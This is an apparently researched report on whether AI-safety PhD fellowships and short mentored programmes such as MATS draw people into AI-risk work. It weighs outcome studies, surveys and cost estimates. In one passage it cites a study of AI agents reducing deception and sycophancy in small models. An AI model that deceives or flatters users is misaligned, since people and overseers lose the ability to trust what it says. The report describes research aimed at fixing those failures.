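Awards may also do less for the strongest students. Among the 10% who published most, Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no increase in the number of papers and only weak evidence of more citations. This would be a concern for a funder as selective as Open Philanthropy, but the researchers defined this group by how much its members published over the whole period, including after the award. If the award turned some good students into top publishers, comparing only top publishers would hide that effect.

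The studies also can't show whether fellowships lead people to work on AI risk, which is what matters most to a funder concerned about AI. They measured papers, degrees and jobs, and someone can do well on all three without working on AI risk.

### Money for postdocs, and two years in a new place

Funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) moderately increased the output of postdocs who stayed in ordinary laboratories. In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied every application for one type of NIH postdoctoral grant from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. Winning a grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, or 20% more. A regression discontinuity and a simpler statistical comparison gave similar estimates.

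Established researchers who won a standard NIH research grant also published about one extra paper, but for them that was only 7% more. An earlier version of Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* suggested that researchers who are turned down for one grant may simply find another. The same could easily be true of a strong machine learning student at Stanford, but it is less likely for a philosopher who wants to spend a postdoc studying the far future.

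The doctors' programme had much larger effects. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) covers 3,075 male doctors who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975. The 1,929 who joined the programme spent two or three years doing research on the NIH campus. The other 1,146 were difficult to study until 2015, when an archivist found index cards for unsuccessful applicants that people had thought were destroyed.

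The doctors who attended went on to publish 93% more papers over their careers. After adjusting for their medical schools, earlier publications and other differences, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect at 60% to 68%. Attending also made the doctors 15 to 21 percentage points more likely to take a research job after their training.

The programme also seems to have changed the style of their work. They did more laboratory research than the other applicants, and their clinical trials more often built on research that connected laboratory methods with disease. These differences lasted for the rest of their careers. Some other measures of style pointed in the same direction but were too imprecise to be conclusive. This is the best evidence here that an early programme can change what people work on as well as how much they produce.

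Selection could still explain part of it, because the interviewers may have noticed enthusiasm or talent that doesn't appear in the records. Azoulay and colleagues hoped to use the Vietnam War draft lottery as a natural experiment, but a doctor's lottery number did not predict whether he attended. They argue instead that interviewers could hardly have spotted a talent for a particular style of research in young doctors, most of whom had published nothing. That argument is persuasive for the doctors but would be weak for FLI's fellows, whose applications described the research they wanted to do.

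The setting was also unusual because serving at the NIH counted as military service. Doctors with little interest in research applied to avoid Vietnam, and many might otherwise have spent their careers treating patients. PhD students have already chosen research, so a fellowship can do much less to draw them into it.

Besides money, the NIH programme gave its trainees a new location, new mentors and daily contact with some of the best medical researchers in the country. An Open Phil fellow usually stayed in the same research group with the same supervisor. GPI's predoctoral jobs and postdocs were much more like the NIH programme.

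The month in Oxford offered some of the same things for a much shorter time, and the length of stay seems to matter. Doctors who stayed at the NIH for three years or more published 101% more than those who never went, compared with 48% more for those who stayed two years. The 12 who left within a year were much like the doctors who never attended. Twelve is a tiny group, and the NIH probably kept the most promising people for longer, so this doesn't prove that a month is too short. But it would be optimistic to expect four weeks to have anything like the effect of two years.

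### Asking people what influenced them

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to learn what brings people into longtermist work by surveying people it considered promising. It invited 242 people, offered each $200 for a survey that probably took about three hours, and got 217 replies. That response rate is excellent, so the main problem is who was invited.

*Introduction & Takeaways* (Rose) acknowledges that the survey data are mainly about success stories. They tell us little about people who started towards longtermist work and gave up, or who might have started in other circumstances. If a fellowship persuaded ten students to work on AI risk and put off another ten, perhaps because its events felt like a club, a survey of people now working on AI risk would include the first ten, who would be grateful for the fellowship, but not the others.

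The wording of the questions also made a large difference to the results. Respondents first listed whatever had most increased their positive impact on the world, and later rated 34 influences from a list. Open Philanthropy came 1st or 2nd on the measures that used the list, but 13th or 15th on those that used unprompted answers. Its staff suggested that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it.

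They also warned readers to mostly ignore where the funder itself ranked. The survey wasn't anonymous to Open Philanthropy, so a young researcher who might need a grant the next year had a reason to rate it favourably. Respondents may also have given it credit for other organisations that it funded. The survey treated Open Philanthropy as a single influence, so even an honest ranking couldn't isolate the effect of the AI fellowship.

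People are also bad at knowing what would have happened otherwise. Anthony Fauci, who became one of America's leading infectious-disease researchers, credited the NIH programme with making his career and thought he would otherwise have practised medicine in New York. He may be right, but he never experienced the alternative, and someone that able and ambitious might have found another way into research.

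The survey is more useful on timing. Rose reports that respondents first came across effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20. Most people start a PhD later than that, so a doctoral fellowship will often reach people who are already interested. The profiles of FLI's fellows fit this pattern.

One result does support the idea of a cohort. When respondents named their most important influences, about 30% of the credit given to organisations, people, writings and discussion groups went to specific people they had dealt with directly. A fellowship that introduces a student to the right two or three people could therefore matter more than its stipend alone would. But the students could have met those people at a conference, which is much cheaper than paying for a doctorate.

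### What one additional person cost

Open Philanthropy committed about $8.7 million to its 41 fellows. The cost of each additional person in the field depends on the share of fellows who do relevant work and the share who would have done it anyway. The first share comes from the 11 fellows whose current posts are known, of whom 27% do risk-relevant work, or 55% if adjacent work is included. Nobody knows the second share, so the table shows results for several possible values.

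| Fellows doing relevant work | Fellows who would have done it anyway | Additional people | Cost per additional person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27% | 10% | 7.1 | $1.2m |
| 27% | 20% | 3.0 | $2.9m |
| 27% | 25% | 0.9 | $9.3m |
| 55% | 40% | 6.0 | $1.5m |
| 55% | 50% | 1.9 | $4.7m |

For instance, in the second row the award raised the share by 7.3 percentage points, or three people out of 41. The 20% figure for those who would have done the work anyway is a guess, and if it were 25% instead, the cost per person would more than triple.

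The 27% is probably too low for the whole programme, but a fuller count wouldn't necessarily make the award look like better value. If Dan Hendrycks and the alignment students of 2022 would have worked on AI risk anyway, counting them would raise both shares by the same amount without changing the number of additional people.

The other programmes give a rough idea of which rows are realistic. If Open Philanthropy's award had the same effect on entering AI risk work as the NSF's had on entering academic research (4.3 percentage points), it added about 1.8 people at $4.9 million each. If its effect was as large as that of the NIH's programme for doctors (15 to 21 points), it added six to nine people at $1.0 million to $1.4 million each. The NSF's fellowship is the better guide because it also paid students who stayed where they were. But it wasn't designed to interest people in a particular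 problem, so Open Philanthropy's award could have had a larger effect.

Whether these prices are too high depends on how long people stay in the field. If someone stays for 20 years, $1.2 million works out to $60,000 per year of work, on top of what their employer pays them. At $9.3 million, it would be about $470,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy could almost certainly have found a better use for the money.

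The calculation also leaves out the benefit of helping people who would have worked on AI risk anyway. If 27% of the fellows (about 11 people) would have done so, and the award made each of them 20% more productive, as the NIH's grants did for postdocs, that would be worth about two extra researchers. This estimate is generous, since the NIH effect covers only five years and a 20% increase in papers isn't a 20% reduction in risk. But a fellowship could be worth something even if it changed nobody's career.

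An award can also draw people away from risk-relevant work, because a prestigious fellowship may help a student get a job at an AI company, including one building more powerful models. The effect was probably negligible for someone like Brown, since any company would have wanted him. It might have mattered for a less famous fellow, in which case the net increase in people doing risk-relevant work could be smaller than the number the award brought in.

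## Why have the programmes stopped, and how do shorter ones compare?

None of the three programmes is taking applications. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) explained why it wanted to run its fellowship less often, but not why the institute itself closed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has said only that it is reassessing its fellowships, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published any reason for ending its own. Programmes that last a few months have grown quickly. They cost much less per person, and most of their traceable alumni work on AI safety. But they don't lead to a degree, and they have little to offer the philosophers and economists GPI wanted to reach.

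### How each programme ended

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy invited applications for its last known class, and it announced the eleven winners in April 2022. The money was for five years, so some winners could still be receiving it in 2027. Open Philanthropy's grant list has no later class. Its old programme page still suggests research topics and has no notice that the programme has ended.

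The fellowship may have stopped because it had become less necessary. Several short programmes now pay people to work on problems similar to Open Philanthropy's suggested topics, which it grouped under reward learning (teaching AI systems goals that are too complicated to write down), reliability and interpretability. Open Philanthropy also had another way to pay for doctorates, which it still runs under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the funder's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, about 80 times the cost of the 2022 class.

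The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran no fellowship in 2024 but planned one for 15 June to 10 July 2025. It's unclear whether that programme took place. GPI gave two dates for opening applications, and the later one, autumn or winter 2025, was after the programme's planned end. GPI closed at the end of July 2025. In its closing statement, it called the summer fellowship successful and gave no reason for shutting down.

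The Future of Life Institute's last deadlines were 21 November 2025 for its two PhD fellowships and 5 January 2026 for its postdoctoral fellowship. It then announced that it would take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme's direction. It has no timeline for a decision and advises prospective applicants to plan accordingly.

### Vivalt's case for running it less often

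The economist Eva Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to direct GPI, as Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. After GPI published new research agendas in November 2024, a reader asked how it could broaden its work on what looked like a shrinking budget. The reader noted that GPI had run no fellowship that year and that Open Philanthropy's website had listed no new grants to GPI for about a year.

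Vivalt replied that funding was tighter than before but that money wasn't why GPI had skipped the fellowship. GPI had funders besides Open Philanthropy, and grants could cover many years. She said GPI skipped it because it took a massive amount of researchers' time, all at one point in the year, and because the top few participants yielded far more benefit than the average one. GPI could therefore run the programme occasionally, select more strictly, and keep most of the benefit. An economics PhD often takes six years, so a student who missed one programme would usually have another chance.

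The reader accepted this and apologised. Vivalt was in a good position to know, and four weeks of individual supervision is a lot of work for a small institute. But she was responding to what she saw as inaccurate gossip about GPI's finances, and she gave no figures for what different participants had achieved. Her explanation covers only the missing year. She was about to leave for personal reasons, and GPI closed about eight months later.

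Suppose the returns to a programme with 20 fellows are skewed, so that two fellows produce 50 units of value each, three produce 10 each, and the other 15 produce one each. The top five then account for 130 of the 145 units. If GPI cut the programme to five places, it would need only a quarter of the supervision, but the value it kept would depend on how well it could pick the most productive fellows in advance.

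| How well GPI can choose | Expected value of five fellows | Share of the original 145 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly | 130 | 90% |
| Well enough to exclude the weakest ten, but no better | 67.5 | 47% |
| No better than chance | 36 | 25% |

In the middle case, GPI would get nearly twice as much value per hour of supervision but lose more than half of the total value. That's a good trade only if the researchers have a better use for the time they save.

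Running the programme less often has a similar effect. Three annual programmes with 60 fellows in total would produce 435 units. If GPI instead ran one programme every three years and perfectly chose the best 20 of those 60, it would get six of the most productive fellows, nine of the next group and five others, for a total of 395 units. That is 91% of the value for a third of the work. But the real loss would be larger than 9%, because some students would have to wait until late in their PhDs, when they had less room to change their thesis.

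Vivalt also expected most global priorities research to happen at other universities, and she saw it as a sign of maturity that most of it already did. If she was right, the field could survive without GPI. But the network she described relied on people meeting and exchanging ideas. GPI had hosted 20 academic workshops for that purpose, and someone else would have to organise future ones.

### Picking the top few in advance

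The best evidence on this comes from MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. MATS (2026) is an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May, of how well the programme's selection process works. It almost certainly comes from MATS staff who wanted to improve their next round of selection, because it draws on applications and mentors' ratings that an outsider wouldn't have. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* also credits someone called Sanyu with noticing a fault in an application form, and according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, he runs the application process. References to a "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the work. It is best to treat the analysis as an internal working document and to check its conclusions against its numbers.

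MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers. It didn't yet have mentors' ratings for those fellows, so it looked at three earlier cohorts. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimated that the application data could explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in those cohorts. A coding test predicted quite well who got in, but had almost no relation to how mentors rated them afterwards. MATS concluded that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

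These percentages may be too low because mentors only rated people MATS had admitted, and an application may be better at separating strong candidates from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. But each estimate used only 55 to 67 fellows, and small samples make a model look better than it is. If the model for the first cohort had five predictors, as its description suggests, five random ones would explain about 9% of the variation on average, slightly more than the 8% MATS found.

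GPI's task was even harder, because it wanted people who would do important academic work over a whole career, whereas a mentor rates a fellow within months. GPI could see afterwards which participants had done best, but it might not have been able to pick them in advance from a CV, a reference and a page of rough ideas.

If a funder can't identify the best people in advance, it can give many people a cheap trial and then spend more on those who do well. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the programme had places for 120 fellows and planned to offer some of them extensions of six months or more. GPI could have done the same with its four-week programme by offering postdocs to the best participants. Vivalt's proposal would have made the trial more selective, which saves time but relies more on the applications.

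Frequent programmes also make it easier to correct mistakes. In MATS's summer 2026 round, mentors ranked 15% of returning applicants as people they might take, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Some of the returning applicants had presumably improved since their last attempt. A student rejected by FLI had to wait a year to try again, and might have started a PhD on something else by then.

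### Do alumni of short programmes stay in the field?

A researcher who went through LinkedIn profiles found 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, a governance research organisation. About 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Roughly 4.5% (about 30 people) worked at the companies building the most advanced models but were not explicitly on a safety team.

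The 80% comes from a quick exercise. AI tools extracted the data, and the researcher judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each job counted as AI safety. The profiles included people who were still on the programmes, which raises the share. Some of the 30 people at AI companies may not be building stronger models.

The missing alumni matter more, because the researcher estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of everyone who had been on the programmes. People who have left the field also have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship on LinkedIn. If the profiles covered a third of alumni, the true share in AI safety could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, depending on what the rest are doing.

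*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* also reports that about 80% of 446 MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. The two figures for the share still in the field agree, but both may be too high because alumni who left are harder to reach by either method.

An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, covered the first four programmes. In 2024, 72 alumni replied, 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment, and only one (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. But the 78% included 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Some may have had stable funding, but others were probably living on short grants or savings while they looked for a job.

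In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and analysed 106 of the 123 replies. The results on where alumni work contradict each other, though this should be the best recent source. Across all cohorts, the table puts about 101 of the 106 at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be counted in both categories. Some overlap is possible, since a safety team at Anthropic might count as both. But the written conclusions also differ from the table. They put the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, while the table has it at 83% or higher in every cohort. The survey is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating how many alumni work at AI companies.

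The survey is more useful on what alumni thought they had gained. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The written conclusions rank connections and credentials above skills, although more alumni named skills. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, and MATS treats them as an upper bound on its impact.

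Even if the 80% figure were reliable, it wouldn't show that short programmes work better than the doctoral fellowships. The short programmes mostly attract people who already want a job in AI safety, whereas Open Philanthropy also chose students who were working on poker or human speech. A fairer comparison would be with FLI's fellows, but nearly all of those with PhD awards are untraced.

### Twelve weeks or five years

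| | Doctoral fellowship | Short programme with a mentor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per person | $250,000 over five years, before tuition | $27,000 plus housing, meals and travel (MATS, summer 2026) |
| Time until it ends | About five years | Ten weeks to five months, sometimes with an extension |
| Training | Several projects and a thesis | Usually one project |
| Credential | A PhD, which most faculty posts require | Possibly a paper and a mentor's reference |
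| Freedom from employers | High, although the supervisor has a lot of influence | Varies, because many mentors work at AI companies and some companies run programmes themselves |

The average Open Phil AI fellowship cost as much as the stipends and computing budgets of nearly eight MATS fellows in summer 2026. But MATS was more expensive per week, at about $2,250 compared with $960 for a doctoral award before tuition. Much of that difference is computing, which MATS budgeted at $12,000 for 12 weeks, while a doctoral fellow had $10,000 a year for all research costs. MATS offers more for winter 2027, when a technical fellow can receive $6,400 a month and use up to $16,000 a month of computing, or about $60,000 in total.

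Companies can spend even more. Almeida (2026) reported in *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* that Anthropic's four-month fellowship paid $3,850 a week. With $15,000 a month for computing, that comes to roughly $125,000 per fellow, more than half the cost of an average Open Phil award. A short programme is therefore only cheap if its fellows don't need much computing. In the LinkedIn data, 11% of participants had done another fellowship afterwards, so getting one person into a job can cost more than one place.

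The 120 places in one MATS summer programme are about twice the number of people (62) that Open Philanthropy and FLI funded between them over nine years. In 2026 MATS moved to three programmes a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and added tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations.

Twelve weeks is long enough to run experiments on an existing model, especially with a mentor who has already chosen a good question. It leaves little time to learn to choose one's own questions, which involves picking some bad ones and starting again. A doctoral student has time for several attempts. Some students use that time poorly, and a weak supervisor can waste years of it, but a short programme can't offer the same practice.

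A fellowship's independence depends on who runs it. OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and pays outside researchers to do what the company calls independent work on safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the fellows get mentors from OpenAI and credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems. Unlike the company's own safety staff, they can't study unreleased models, but they still depend on OpenAI for money and advice. FLI's worry that students who want a job at a company will hesitate to criticise it applies at least as much to these fellows.

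### Is a doctorate too slow?

A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, and AI systems already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

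If agents can do this in 2026, a funder might reasonably doubt that people who finish training in 2031 will have much left to contribute. A student's first project could be obsolete before they finish their thesis. The most important decisions about how to control advanced AI might also come before 2031, in which case it would be better to have 120 people working on the problem by the end of the summer.

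PhD students do research throughout their degrees, as Stephen Casper did with his 2023 papers on language models, so this argument is wrong to treat them as contributing nothing until graduation. The five-year delay applies mainly to producing new professors. Some fellows on short programmes also take time to produce results. According to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of the 295 people it tracked from eight cohorts had published at least one paper after the programme, but only 12 of the 87 in the newest cohort had.

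Anthropic's result also concerns failures that people already knew how to measure. Someone still has to notice new kinds of failure, decide which ones matter, and check whether an AI system's apparent solution works. Doctoral training might prepare people well for this, because much of it is learning to judge research. But experienced researchers at companies can teach judgement too, and nobody has shown that a thesis is the best way to learn it.

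Universities also supply some of the mentors the short programmes depend on. MATS needed 100 mentors for its 120 summer fellows. Casper, who leads a MATS stream, trained through a PhD. If funders only paid for short programmes, more mentors would have to come from companies and non-profits, which can't easily spare their best people three times a year. A professor can also criticise an AI company without risking their job, although one who relies on that company for research money may still hesitate.

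The case for a doctorate is strongest in theoretical research. Petra Kosonen's thesis on tiny probabilities of vast value would have been hard to fit into 12 weeks, and so would much of Nisan Stiennon's work on how idealised agents bargain. MATS does have a theory track, but its students have to pick problems small enough to make progress on in one season. AI could speed up the mathematical parts of such work, but it is less clear how much it would speed up research on what we owe to future people, where philosophers disagree about the premises.

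A sensible funder would probably use both short programmes and long awards. Short programmes are better for filling research jobs quickly and finding out who is good at the work. A long award suits someone who has already done well in a short programme and either wants to become a professor or has a question that needs years. Funding people in this order would also help with the problem Vivalt described, because a funder can learn more from a few months of someone's research than from an application.

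### Who pays for a PhD now?

Neither FLI nor Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) seems to have launched a new doctoral fellowship in 2026. But students can still get PhD funding from Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, which is for people who want to reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. They can apply at any time and usually get an answer within six weeks. There is no fixed number of awards.

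This programme was already making grants in 2020, alongside the fellowship, so it isn't strictly a successor. Open Philanthropy let students with existing funding apply for the AI fellowship, while Coefficient Giving looks for cases where its money would make a difference and may turn down a promising student who has equivalent support elsewhere. But it counts existing funding as insufficient if that funding restricts what the student can study or requires a lot of teaching, so a student tied to a supervisor's robotics grant could still qualify.

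Cecil Abungu received a grant in late 2021 for a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge. Without it, he said, "I would probably have to do other kinds of work" to pay for the degree. This suggests the grant probably gave him more time to study, rather than a place on the course. He may not be typical, since he is one of four recipients whom Coefficient Giving chose to profile, but the three fellowships lack even one account of this kind. A drawback of individual grants like his is that they don't come with a cohort or a title that other academics would recognise.

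The open award most similar to the old fellowships is a small one for research on cooperation problems involving AI systems, such as how agents with different goals can avoid conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and events with other researchers. Applications close on 20 December 2026. The previous round offered top candidates a living stipend of up to $40,000 a year, according to *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th*, but the 2027 fellowship doesn't cover living costs or tuition.

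The Cooperative AI Foundation's award now looks more like the Forethought Foundation's £5,000 stipend than FLI's fellowship. The Cooperative AI Foundation does ask how likely it is that very similar research would happen soon anyway, which would have been a useful question for the three older programmes.

Companies and governments offer AI researchers plenty of money, but most of it has no special focus on catastrophic risk. Google announced $13 million for 148 researchers (Yeh 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*), more in one year than Open Philanthropy committed to all five of its classes. In October, UKRI, the UK's public research funder, announced 20 Turing AI Fellows working on subjects from personalised medicine to nuclear safety. Schmidt Sciences chose 22 early-career researchers for its 2026 AI2050 programme, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The programme's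 aim of making AI benefit society in the long term is closer to the old fellowships' purpose.

Some companies fund safety research at universities on a much smaller scale. The UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* describes an award from Mace AI for one doctoral student in a University of Virginia lab that works on interpretability and safety.

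None of these replaces what GPI did for philosophers and economists. A philosophy student who wants to write about the long-term future could apply to Coefficient Giving, whose criteria are broad enough to include them. But most of the new money is for AI, and a grant for living costs doesn't include a month in Oxford with people who have spent years on the same questions.
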